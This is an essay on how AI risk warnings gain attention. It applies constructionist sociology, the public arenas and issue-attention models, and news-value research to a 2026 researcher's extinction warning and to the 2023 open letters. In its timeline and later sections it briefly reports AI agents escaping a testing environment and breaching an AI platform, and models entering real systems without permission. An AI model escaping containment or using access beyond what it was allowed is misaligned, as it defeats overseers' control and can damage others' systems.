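# How AI risk warnings gain attention and legitimacy in public debate

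## What AI risk warnings are and how sociologists study public claims

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence is doing harm, or could do so, and that someone should act. Scientists, campaigners, officials and employees of AI companies issue these warnings, but only some become major news, even among warnings with much the same content. One that did came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, who wrote on the social network X in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported that his post had more than 125 million views. Other researchers had already left leading laboratories over safety, and The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his message as the latest in a series from inside the industry.

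A few dates, for orientation:

- Mid-twentieth century: researchers in control theory describe problems from which today's worry about uncontrollable AI descends, by the account of Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT, and public interest in AI surges.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems. Other researchers object that it neglects harms AI already causes.
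- July 2026: OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escape a testing environment and breach the AI platform Hugging Face, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* recounts.
- September 2026: Coxon posts his warning.

### The parts of a warning

In sociology, a warning is a kind of claim, which is a public statement that some condition is harmful and that someone should do something about it. A complete warning includes a harm, its probability, a date and a demand for a remedy, but many warnings lack at least one of these.

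Coxon's warning had three of the four parts: a harm (the death of everyone), a date (the end of the decade) and a remedy. He suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. For the probability, he said only that it "could" happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. This is a separate forecast over a much longer period than Coxon's, which had about four years left.

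The parts of a warning are best considered separately because people can accept one and reject another. Someone may think extinction is possible but a ban would be useless, or doubt that extinction is possible and still want companies to slow down. If a warning gives no date or probability, it is also very hard to judge afterwards whether events matched the forecast.

*Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, a paper on teaching students to read the news, divides claims differently, into grounds, warrants and conclusions. The grounds are the supposed facts, the warrant is the reason those facts call for action, and the conclusion is the action. The harm, probability and date in a warning all belong to its grounds. An extinction warning hardly needs a stated warrant, since few people need persuading that the death of everyone would be bad. Someone who warns that a hiring program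 treats applicants unfairly has to do more to justify the warrant, because listeners may agree about what the program does and still disagree about what fairness requires. According to the paper, a claim can work even if its grounds are false, as long as the audience believes them.

### Extinction warnings and present-harm warnings

An extinction warning is a claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them. A present-harm warning is a claim that AI is already causing, or is about to cause, harms such as bias, fraud, lost jobs or hacking.

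Each kind of warning has its usual speakers, and the popular picture divides them into two hostile camps, which Bristow and colleagues call Ethics and Alignment. People in Ethics come from research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and they worry about discrimination, the treatment of workers and corporate power. People in Alignment worry about a powerful system whose goals do not match human interests. In the stereotype, they draw on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Ethics accuses Alignment of speculation that draws money and regulators away from people AI is hurting now. Alignment replies that Ethics dismisses catastrophe without a sound argument.

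Bristow and colleagues describe this picture in order to challenge it. They do find an underlying disagreement. People in Alignment generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control, while people in Ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the dispute over urgency and funding follows from this difference. But both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsible development, worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. Many researchers agree with parts of each position or with neither.

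It is safer to classify statements than people, because the same person can warn about both extinction and present harm. Coxon, who had just issued the best-known extinction warning of the year, told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He said the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure.

The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", don't help much either, because they suggest a gap in time that may not exist. Coxon's date was about four years away, and bias will be a problem for as long as anyone can foresee. Bristow and colleagues also object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction, since someone the police arrest because of a biased system would reasonably think her safety was at stake.

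A more useful way to distinguish the speakers is by how they frame the issue. A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it. *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* (Miller, 2018) explains that the sociologist Donileen Loseke separates these tasks into three frames: a diagnostic frame identifies the problem and its cause, a motivational frame gives reasons to care, and a prognostic frame justifies the response. Coxon used the frame of a race. He said companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for racing, and called on them to coordinate or stop. A researcher on algorithmic bias may instead blame the same companies for selling software that reproduces existing inequalities, and ask that they be held accountable for what they build.

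Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such frames in about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.39 million Twitter posts, using topic models, which pick out groups of related words. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. People repeatedly debated how developers make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a mind, and how to use AI, above all whether to slow down or speed up its development. The interviewees relied on frames partly because they found it hard to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. They all spoke English, and the researchers found them through professional events on LinkedIn, so the interviews are better evidence about the industry than about the public.

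Anthis and colleagues also summarise an analysis of AI news by Gilardi and colleagues, which proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balanced view of risks, and effective accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster. Warnings about existential risk and warnings about immediate risks therefore compete with each other and with people who are not warning about anything, in what sociologists call a framing contest.

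### Social problems as something people do

People commonly think of a social problem as a condition that harms a large number of people. In *Making Sense of Social Problems*, Best and Harris (2013) call this the objectivist view and criticize it because nobody can say how many people make a large number or how much harm is enough. The view is also hard to apply to warnings about human extinction from AI, because the harm has not yet happened to anyone, and so extinction would not count as a social problem until it occurred.

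Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse proposed a different starting point in an article, *Social Problems* (1973), and developed it in their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They defined a social problem as a process in which members of a society assert grievances and, by asserting them, define some condition as a problem. This constructionist approach studies what people say and do in public, such as petition drives, boycotts and publicity campaigns. A claims-maker is a person or organisation that claims some condition is a problem. The Future of Life Institute was a claims-maker when it issued its 2023 letter, and so were the researchers who objected to the letter. Claims-makers meet in public arenas, which are settings where problems compete for attention, such as the news, a legislature or a court. When CNN interviewed Coxon, his warning entered the arena of television news, where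 it competed with the day's other stories.

Spector and Kitsuse studied how such activities come to take the form they do, and left aside why people join in. This approach helps with the recurring argument over whether extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests by making their product sound powerful. Coxon anticipated the argument and wrote that his message was "not a marketing stunt". Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, explains that the two sociologists treated talk of values and motives as one of the resources people use to defend a claim. A constructionist would note both the suspicion and the denial and watch which one other people repeated, without needing to settle what Coxon's motives were.

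They also sketched a natural history of social problems in four stages. Groups first assert that a condition exists and is offensive. An official agency then responds. Next, people dissatisfied with the response make claims again, and in the last stage some of them set up alternative institutions. Miller reports that Joel Best later added a stage for the media and the public between the first claims and the official response, and ended the sequence with the public's judgment of the policy.

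AI warnings fit the scheme only loosely. Some researchers who study present harms complain that prominent government responses have adopted the outlook of people who fear extinction, which is a third-stage complaint about officials. Many of the same researchers also deny that there is any serious risk of extinction, which is a first-stage argument. Miller objects more generally that the natural history leads sociologists to study campaigns that ended in laws and agencies, and so to treat only the issues in those campaigns as real problems. A study of only well-known AI warnings would have the same flaw, because it would have no failures to compare with the successes.

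*Constructing a Social Problem* (Schoenfeld, Meier and Griffin, 1979) followed the environment as a public issue from before it drew wide attention. The study traced the word "environmental", in its modern comprehensive sense, to a 1959 textbook by the ecologist Raymond Dasmann. Over the next decade the term spread through books, conference papers, government reports and bills in Congress. Daily newspapers covered polluted rivers and crowded parks as separate stories until around 1969 and 1970, when they began to treat the environment as a single subject. In this case interest groups took up the issue first, then government, then the daily press.

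Other writers had credited the Santa Barbara oil spill of 1969 or the first Earth Day in 1970 with finally leading the press to cover the environment. Schoenfeld and colleagues instead credited the view of the Earth from the moon, which television broadcast in 1969. Because all three events fell within a year and a half, their choice is more a judgement than a finding. The ten-year delay is much better documented, and it shows that respectable people can put a claim in print long before newspapers treat it as a subject. Coxon's warning, by contrast, went from a social network to the international press within days.

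### What a successful claim proves

Spector and Kitsuse called the conditions in people's claims "putative", which means supposed or alleged, not imaginary. Schneider describes the word as a declaration of agnosticism, meaning that the sociologist asks whether people keep a claim going over time (its viability) and leaves others to judge whether it is valid. The term caused so much confusion that Ibarra and Kitsuse later replaced it with "condition-category", to direct attention to the language people use.

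A claim's viability does not always match its validity. Best and Harris point out that people in late seventeenth-century Salem took accusations of witchcraft seriously, while police officers and journalists now would not. Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, notes that researchers have found no public claims about some long-standing harmful conditions, often because the people who suffered had no voice. So 125 million views are not evidence that AI will kill anyone, and a sociologist who explains those views by the speaker's job, the timing and the wording has not refuted him. Loseke and Best (2015), in *Constructionist Futures*, complain that critics regularly miss this and mistake a method for studying how people give meaning to a condition for a denial that the condition does harm.

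A harder objection bears directly on why Coxon's warning made headlines when similar ones had not. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch raised it in 1985 under the name "ontological gerrymandering". As Woolgar later restated it, constructionists typically observe that the public response to a condition changed, assert that the condition itself did not, and conclude that the cause must be social. The second step is a factual claim about the condition, which constructionists had promised not to make. In the stock example, marijuana laws and attitudes changed while the drug supposedly stayed the same. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, observes that the drug probably did change, since growers bred it to be stronger.

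AI changed between 2023 and 2026. The letter of March 2023 was about systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of testing environments or got into real computer systems without permission. People reading an identical warning in each year would therefore have had different evidence about AI. Some of the attention in 2026 may have been a response to changes in AI itself, and explaining it only through journalists and audiences assumes, without checking, that it was not.

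Constructionists divided after the 1985 objection. Strict constructionists forbid any reference to objective reality, so they could analyze the Hugging Face breach only as something people talked about. Contextual constructionists, who are far more numerous according to Loseke and Best, focus on how people make claims but allow careful reference to the facts. The contextual version seems better for studying AI warnings, because a strict constructionist cannot ask whether the incidents of 2026 helped make the warnings credible. Puddephatt would go further, as he thinks sociologists cannot avoid making factual claims about the world they study and should accept that they are claims-makers themselves.

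## Why attention is scarce and how messages are selected

Changes in AI may help explain why people took warnings more seriously in 2026 than in 2023, but those changes alone cannot explain why one warning becomes major news while a similar one does not. Part of the reason is that the public cannot pay attention to every warning, and sociologists have several models of which ones receive attention.

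### Competition between problems

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in public arenas, and each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on the number of problems it can deal with at one time. Maratea, who applies the model to blogs in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, explains that a newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a private foundation has only so much money it is free to spend. Courts, films, books, religious organisations and professional societies are also arenas.

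People make far more claims than public arenas can take in, so most claims never get in, and those that do must compete to stay. The result is a steep hierarchy. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary by Geels and Penna in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number hold some public attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them alive, and most remain on the margins.

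Maratea lists five principles that Hilgartner and Bosk thought governed the selection:

- Claims-makers do better when they present a problem in a dramatic and persuasive way.
- They have to keep finding new material, usually by tying the problem to current events, because an arena becomes saturated when it receives the same message again and again.
- A problem has an advantage when political or economic interests adopt it.
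- The way each arena is organised affects which problems suit it.
- Claims go further when they touch on something a culture is already preoccupied with.

Extinction warnings are dramatic, but they are hard to keep new once the public has heard them many times. Someone who has already said that AI could kill everybody has no greater harm to warn of, so anything new has to come from elsewhere, such as a different speaker, a nearer date or a recent incident. Coxon's message had all three, and the incident, the Hugging Face breach, was only about two months old. Present-harm warnings are usually less dramatic, but the people who make them get new material more regularly, from each fraud or wrongful arrest.

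Attention to a problem grows through the links between arenas. A problem that succeeds in one arena is more likely to spread to others, and attention there can send people back to the first. A newspaper story may prompt a legislative hearing, for example, which then gives newspapers another story. Coxon's warning moved in this way from X to newspapers and then to television. Hilgartner and Bosk's abstract describes a tension between this feedback and the limits on growth, which together produce "successive waves of problem definitions". For AI, this suggests the subject could stay in the news while the problem people see in it keeps changing, from bias to jobs to hacking to extinction and back again.

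Attention is still limited on the internet, even though a social network can hold any number of posts. Maratea studied this in blogs, whose number grew from about 50 in 1999 to between 2.4 and 4.1 million in 2004. Readers had no more time than before, and they and the journalists who followed blogs concentrated on a few of them. The political blog Daily Kos received nearly 560,000 visits a day in March 2006, while almost 90% of blogs got fewer than 100 hits. Bloggers also still depended largely on the traditional media to take up their claims.

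The number of views Coxon's post received on X suggests that he depended on newspapers less than those bloggers did. But a view doesn't show that someone read the post, which was competing with an enormous number of others that week. The main constraint was now readers' time rather than newspaper space, and a ranking algorithm handled some of the selection that an editor would have done.

### The issue-attention cycle

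An older model puts more weight on the public's own loss of interest. The economist Anthony Downs proposed it in an article about environmental concern in the United States, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that what people see as a crisis depends less on changes in real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. Downs divided the cycle into five stages, which may last for different lengths of time but almost always come in this order:

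1. **The pre-problem stage.** A harmful condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** The public suddenly becomes aware of the problem, often after dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it fairly soon.
3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that large groups would have to make sacrifices. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars that millions of people want to drive.
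4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. By this time another problem is usually entering the second stage.
5. **The post-problem stage.** The problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up while interest was high usually survive, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

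The stages are the best-remembered part of the article, according to Gupta (2015), but Downs did not think every problem went through them. The problems that do go through them generally have three traits to some degree: most people suffer much less from them than some minority does, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they have no exciting qualities or have lost the ones they had.

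A warning about a biased hiring program fits this description well. The applicants whom the program treats unfairly are probably a minority, employers and software companies benefit, and there isn't much to show on television. Extinction warnings fit less well. Everyone would suffer if they came true, though nobody is suffering yet, and AI agents escaping from a testing environment make an exciting story. But like Downs's examples, these warnings call for an expensive remedy. The temporary ban that Coxon suggested would cost investors money and deny users better products. If Downs was right, attention to extinction warnings should decline once people take such proposals seriously enough to work out what they would lose.

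Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than by the time the public became interested, and he gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. This part of his scheme fits AI poorly if the danger grows as systems become more capable, because the worst conditions may then arrive after the public has lost interest.

Downs agrees with Hilgartner and Bosk that public attention seldom lasts, but they give different reasons. In Downs's account, people turn away mainly because they have learned how hard and costly a solution would be. In Hilgartner and Bosk's public arenas model, people may still be willing to hear about a problem but hear less of it because another problem has taken its place or its promoters have run out of new material. Their model also has no fixed sequence of stages. A problem's fate depends on what it is competing with, and it can fade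 from newspapers while courts or professional societies are still dealing with it.

These differences are hard to test, and the available evidence supports parts of both accounts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used changes in the organisations of the US federal government as a measure of policy activity, and found that activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. This fits Downs's claim that a burst of attention leaves new institutions in place, and the idea that arenas influence one another. It provides little evidence on whether people lost interest because of the cost.

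AIDS is harder for Downs to explain. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, asked how the media can keep treating a problem as important for years, and complained that existing theories mainly described the first short burst of coverage. Hilgartner and Bosk can explain long-running coverage more easily, provided new developments keep coming. AI seems to have a steady supply of these too, since companies regularly release new systems and people find new uses and faults in them.

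Some problems never reach the second stage of the attention cycle. Nisbet (2006) applied attention cycles and public arenas to plant biotechnology, which had caused much less controversy in the United States than in the rest of the world. When a technology alarms people in one country but hardly bothers them in another, its risks alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Reactions to AI may vary in a similar way, so a warning that succeeds in the American press may not succeed elsewhere.

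### Messages that survive and get copied

In 2004 the sociologist Ruud Koopmans proposed a model that starts from the same shortage of space but follows individual messages instead of whole problems. A message can be a speech, a petition or even a violent attack, as long as other people learn of it through the media. The public sphere, where people communicate about public matters, can hold only a small share of the messages they send.

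Koopmans took the logic of the model from Darwin and explained it at greater length in *The Missing Link Between Structure and Agency* (2005). Evolution requires more of something than the environment can sustain. He thought politics clearly met this condition, as activists alone could fill every newspaper column and every hour of radio and television. Evolution also requires variation, and no two organisations make exactly the same demands, describe the problem in exactly the same way or use identical tactics. Some variants must then do better than others. Koopmans thought messages were selected mostly by other people's reactions, much as animals are selected in large part by the other living things around them. Finally, the variants that do well reproduce, which for a message means that people repeat it or copy its form.

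Three mechanisms carry out the selection:

- **Visibility** is how many channels carry a message, and how prominently they carry it.
- **Resonance** is how much public reaction a message provokes from other actors, whether for or against it.
- **Legitimacy** is how far those reactions support the message on balance, which is a separate matter from whether it is true.

People must see a message before they can react to it, and their reactions may make it more visible because journalists can report those too. Hostile reactions can therefore help a message spread even as they reduce its legitimacy.

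Warnings can come to share the features that attract attention without anyone planning it or working out what those features are. Suppose several researchers leave AI companies and each explains why in a different way. Newspapers report the one who gives a date for human extinction and ignore the one who describes weak testing procedures. The next researcher to leave may include a date simply because the warnings she has seen include one. Another, who would have written about testing, may decide it isn't worth the trouble. After a while, most published warnings include dates.

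Koopmans makes the same point about competition, which he says "need neither be perceived nor intended". A protest that fills the front page leaves less room for other groups, even if its organisers wish them well. He also doubts that people can usually foresee how others will respond, since most protests go unreported and most campaigning organisations don't last long. The effectiveness of an AI warning is therefore poor evidence that its author was seeking publicity, although people often infer this. The warning may look perfectly designed to attract attention only because dozens of less striking ones disappeared.

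The model also applies to the complaint that extinction warnings take attention away from people AI is harming now. Koopmans accepts that coverage of one protest sometimes helps others get coverage, particularly while a wave of protest is growing, but he argues that this can't be the usual effect, or the media would soon contain nothing but protests. So the complaint could be right at some times and wrong at others. A famous extinction warning might at first prompt reporters to write about AI bias as well, then crowd out stories about bias once editors feel they have run enough about AI.

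If the only evidence that a message suited its environment is that it survived, the theory is circular and explains nothing. Koopmans makes much the same objection to theories of rational choice, which explain what people do by the gains and losses they expect. He argues that saying successful activists chose rationally is empty if success is the only evidence for it. His own model avoids the problem only if researchers can measure visibility, resonance and legitimacy separately from the copying that these are supposed to cause.

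He also acknowledges that evolutionary theories are much better at explaining the past than at predicting the future. For AI warnings, the model supports only a general expectation that new ones will come to resemble whichever earlier ones drew the most reaction and support. After September 2026, that would mean more warnings from departing employees, with near dates and talk of a race. The model can't predict which of them will make headlines next.

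### The riots in Hoyerswerda

Whether a message spreads depends partly on what people are already arguing about. A discursive opportunity is a state of public debate that raises or lowers a message's chance of spreading. Koopmans illustrates it mainly with violence against foreigners in Germany. The media barely covered a 1990 riot in the eastern town of Hoyerswerda. But when another riot broke out there in 1991, during a heated national debate about asylum, attackers across the country copied it.

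Koopmans gives the number of attacks and the share aimed at asylum seekers in each half of 1991. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his figures.

| | First half of 1991 | Second half of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | 26 | 140 |
| Asylum seekers' share of targets | 9% | 55% |
| Attacks on asylum seekers | 2 or 3 | about 77 |
| Attacks on others | about 24 | about 63 |

Attacks on asylum seekers rose roughly thirtyfold, while attacks on everyone else rose two- to threefold. This pattern is consistent with people copying a particular kind of attack and not just becoming more violent in general. Koopmans attributes the difference to the asylum debate, which had made everyone ready to react to the subject of asylum seekers. An attack on them was therefore much more likely to get coverage and a response than a year earlier.

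The counts come from a newspaper that reported fewer than 20% of violent acts. Its editors could have become more interested in such attacks just when the attacks were supposedly becoming more common. If the paper reported 4% of attacks in the first half of the year and just under 20% in the second, the true numbers would have been about 650 and a little over 700, and better coverage would explain nearly all of the apparent rise. The shift towards asylum seekers doesn't prove that the rise was real, because a national debate about asylum would draw editors' attention to those attacks.

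It seems more likely that violence did increase and the newspaper exaggerated the increase than that reporting improved fivefold within a few months. The newspaper's count is a reasonable measure of how many attacks the public could read about. But the size of the exaggeration matters because Koopmans needs to know how many attacks there were to show that people copied the Hoyerswerda riot.

The contrast between the two riots has other explanations. Germany reunified in 1990, so newspapers had an unusual amount of other news to print that year, and limited carrying capacity alone might explain the poor coverage of the first riot. The asylum debate may also have encouraged attackers directly. After months of hearing politicians describe asylum seekers as a national problem, someone could have decided to attack a hostel without having read about Hoyerswerda.

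A larger comparison can partly separate these possibilities, which a comparison of two riots can't do. *Discursive opportunities and the evolution of right-wing violence in Germany* (Koopmans and Olzak, 2004) models the number of attacks in different German states over time. It finds that the visibility, resonance and legitimacy of right-wing violence in public debate each had a statistically significant effect on the rate of violence against different target groups. This supports the theory much more than Hoyerswerda does, because the evidence comes from more than one town and one year. The study also treats the three mechanisms as measurable quantities, which partly answers the worry about circularity.

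A statistically significant result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may still be small. A model of this kind also can't fully correct for selective reporting. A newspaper that pays more attention to a type of violence will print more discussion of it and record more of the attacks, so discussion and recorded attacks will rise together even if nobody copies anyone.

The German research also describes a period when a few newspapers and broadcasters carried most public debate. Wahlström and Törnberg (2021), in *Social Media Mechanisms for Right-Wing Political Violence in the 21st Century*, argue that researchers need a broader way of measuring discursive opportunities now that so much debate happens on social networks. Their argument applies fairly strongly to AI warnings such as Coxon's. Researchers can count posts and open letters where people publish them, and so learn how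 many warnings failed. Counting only the warnings in newspapers would repeat the problem in the German research, and researchers could mistake editors' growing interest for growing alarm among scientists.

### Global warming and the summer of 1988

Scientists' warnings about global warming are a closer parallel to AI risk warnings than the violent attacks in the German case, because they concern a future danger. They attracted little public attention until 1988, when the United States had an extraordinarily hot and dry summer. In 1992 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the heat and drought had created a social scare, which made people listen to the scientists. He concluded that environmental claims do best when they "piggyback" on dramatic real-world events.

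Ungar meant this as an addition to the public arenas model. Hilgartner and Bosk had concentrated on what claims-makers do and how arenas select among claims, while Ungar focused on the audience, which may be much more receptive at some times than at others. Maratea explains that a dramatic event gives claims-makers something tangible to point to and diagnose, but an event alone isn't enough. In *Media Storm Fire Triangle*, the political scientist Amber Boydstun compares a burst of heavy news coverage to a fire, which needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Her conditions for such a burst are the event, recent coverage of similar matters, attention from activists, politicians or the public, and room for the story in the news at the time.

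The hot summer changed how people felt about the scientists' claim but added little evidence for it, since a single summer can be hot for many reasons. By the time Ungar wrote, four years later, demands for action had weakened, attention had moved to other issues, and global warming had lost some of its standing as a celebrity problem. Maratea notes that audiences generally become less receptive once their concern about an event eases. Global warming has since returned to the centre of public debate more than once, much as Downs's fifth stage would suggest, so Ungar had described only the end of the first wave.

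This is one case, and in hindsight it is easy to find a dramatic event shortly before almost any rise in attention. The summer of 1988 is a more plausible cause than most because millions of people felt the heat themselves.

The Hugging Face breach is the obvious counterpart for AI. Like a drought in the case of global warming, it gave people a small, immediate example of the much larger danger experts were describing. The breach should probably have a weaker effect, since most people only read about it. On Ungar's account, Coxon's post would have attracted far less attention if he had published it in June 2026, and attention to warnings like his should fall if no further incidents follow.

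Downs and Hilgartner and Bosk would also expect attention to fall in a quiet year, so we could not tell from a decline which account is right. A year with many incidents would be more informative. If each new breach brought the warnings back into the news, that would support Ungar. If people stopped paying attention even as incidents continued, saturation or Downs's account of discouragement and boredom would be the better explanation. Testing Koopmans's model would instead require checking whether warnings published after September 2026 resembled Coxon's more than earlier ones did.

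## Visibility and the choices of journalists

A warning must be visible before it can succeed in any other way, and its visibility to most of the public still depends heavily on journalists. Koopmans (2004), in *Movements and media*, argued that the decisive encounters between activists and officials now happen in the mass media. Officials respond to activists as the media depict them, and activists learn of those responses through the media too. A warning that no newspaper or broadcaster carries therefore has little chance of an official response, however good its evidence.

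### What visibility measures

A rough score for a message's visibility is the number of channels that carry it multiplied by the average prominence they give it. Suppose a front-page story is worth 5 points and a paragraph on an inside page 1 point. A warning on two front pages then scores 10, the same as a warning that ten newspapers each mention in an inside-page paragraph. The points are arbitrary, and a researcher who gave front pages 20 points would rank the first warning well ahead.

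A view count is a narrower measure because it records only how often one platform displayed a post. The count for Coxon's post on X leaves out people who heard about it only from CNN or a newspaper.

Standing, by contrast, belongs to a speaker rather than a message. People have standing when the media and officials treat their views as ones that count. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, keeps his standing even in a month when he says nothing. An unknown employee could write a widely read post and still have no standing if no reporter asks for her opinion afterward.

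People with standing gain visibility much more easily. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. The gatekeepers, who decide what a channel carries and how prominently, can also be few. In a sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. Someone with a warning about AI may need to interest only a handful of reporters, but those reporters also hear from other people with warnings.

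### What makes a warning newsworthy

Journalists often find it hard to explain why something is news. Harcup and O'Neill (2016) give "Because it just is!" as a typical answer in *What is news?* Researchers therefore look for features that published stories share, which they call news values. In 2001 Harcup and O'Neill studied the main stories on the pages of three British daily newspapers and concluded that a story generally needed at least one of ten news values. The table applies their list to AI warnings.

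| News value | Extinction warning | Present-harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Power elite | Often, since heads of AI companies issue or answer them | When a large company or public agency uses the system |
| Celebrity | When a famous scientist or businessman signs | Seldom, though fake nude images of Taylor Swift made news |
| Entertainment | The drama of an insider who quits | The human interest of a victim's story |
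| Surprise | High when people who build AI warn against it, lower with repetition | Depends on the case |
| Bad news | Yes | Yes |
| Good news | No | No |
| Magnitude | As high as possible | Usually lower |
| Relevance | Everyone in general, nobody in particular | Strong for readers who could be the next victim |
| Follow-up | After a new AI system or an incident | After each new case |
| Newspaper's agenda | Depends on the outlet | Depends on the outlet |

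*How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) summarises a similar list taught to American journalism students, which adds timeliness and proximity to the reader. Extinction warnings do badly on both. They can involve a famous speaker, an argument between experts and the highest possible stakes, but there is usually no recent event to report, no place to photograph and no victim to interview.

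An open letter partly makes up for this, because reporters can treat its publication as an event even if the danger it describes has no date. A letter is also cheap to cover, since it comes with its text and a list of well-known people to quote. Harcup and O'Neill cite Sigurd Allern's argument that commercial pressure favours stories that cost little to pursue, particularly when someone hands the journalist well-prepared material. A reporter may need months to establish that a hiring program treats applicants unfairly, so a newspaper short of money will find the letter easier. Some journalists still do such investigations. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and the problems of COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending.

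Researchers usually derive lists of news values from stories that newspapers printed, so they can't tell whether the rejected stories lacked the same features. Nor can they easily tell whether a journalist chose a story for its conflict or added the conflict while writing it, for example by phoning a sceptic. Harcup and O'Neill accept these limits and add that luck plays a part, as when a planned story falls through and an editor revives one she had discarded.

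Oliver and Myers avoided the problem of rejected stories by starting from police records. They identified 382 public events in one small American city during one year, including protests, parades and ceremonies, and found that local newspapers covered 32% of them. Events were more likely to be covered if they were large, involved conflict, took place in central locations or had business sponsors. This is much better evidence that conflict helps a message get into the news, although editors in a small city choose from fewer events than editors at a national newspaper do.

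Laws can also prompt news coverage. In *All the Right Movements?*, Amenta and Elliott studied how four major American newspapers covered social movements in the twentieth century. They argue that a policy keeps a movement in the news because, when legislators amend or repeal it or courts rule on it, reporters need someone to speak for the people it affects. Their results support this for most movements when other conditions are also present, such as many organisations or a capacity for disruption, but not for movements of the right. If AI follows the usual pattern, each new AI law should give people who warn about AI more opportunities to be quoted, even in years without a dramatic incident.

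### Two warnings in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports that Max Tegmark, a Swedish physicist, initiated the letter. The signatories included AI researchers and heads of technology companies, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so it combined warnings about present harms with something close to an extinction warning.

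The open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems had nearly all the qualities editors look for in a story. One signatory, Elon Musk, was a celebrity and a co-founder of OpenAI who had fallen out with the company, which supplied conflict. It was surprising that people in the technology industry wanted to halt some of its work. GPT-4 had come out that month, so the letter also followed up a story already in the news. And because it proposed a pause of a specific length, reporters could ask anyone in the field whether they were for or against it.

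Responses to the letter quickly became a second story. Timnit Gebru and other researchers responded with a statement from the DAIR Institute, a research organisation she founded, asking for attention to concrete harms instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the letter asked for too little and argued for shutting down AI development.

Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention has focused on long-term risks and human extinction since the letter. The letter probably contributed, but the interest had started earlier. Ezra Klein, one of the journalists they mention as an example, published his *New York Times* column on 12 March, before the letter appeared. The launch of ChatGPT had already made AI a major subject, and it is hard to say how much of that spring's coverage would have happened without the letter.

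Their own data, from Sweden, suggest a different pattern. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that focused on it. From 2022 onwards, these articles put more emphasis on short-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of them, companies 15 and politicians 14. The sample is small and covers opinion writers rather than reporters, but it suggests that a famous extinction warning doesn't necessarily make extinction the main subject of debate, even in its initiator's home country.

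On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single-sentence warning in which it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

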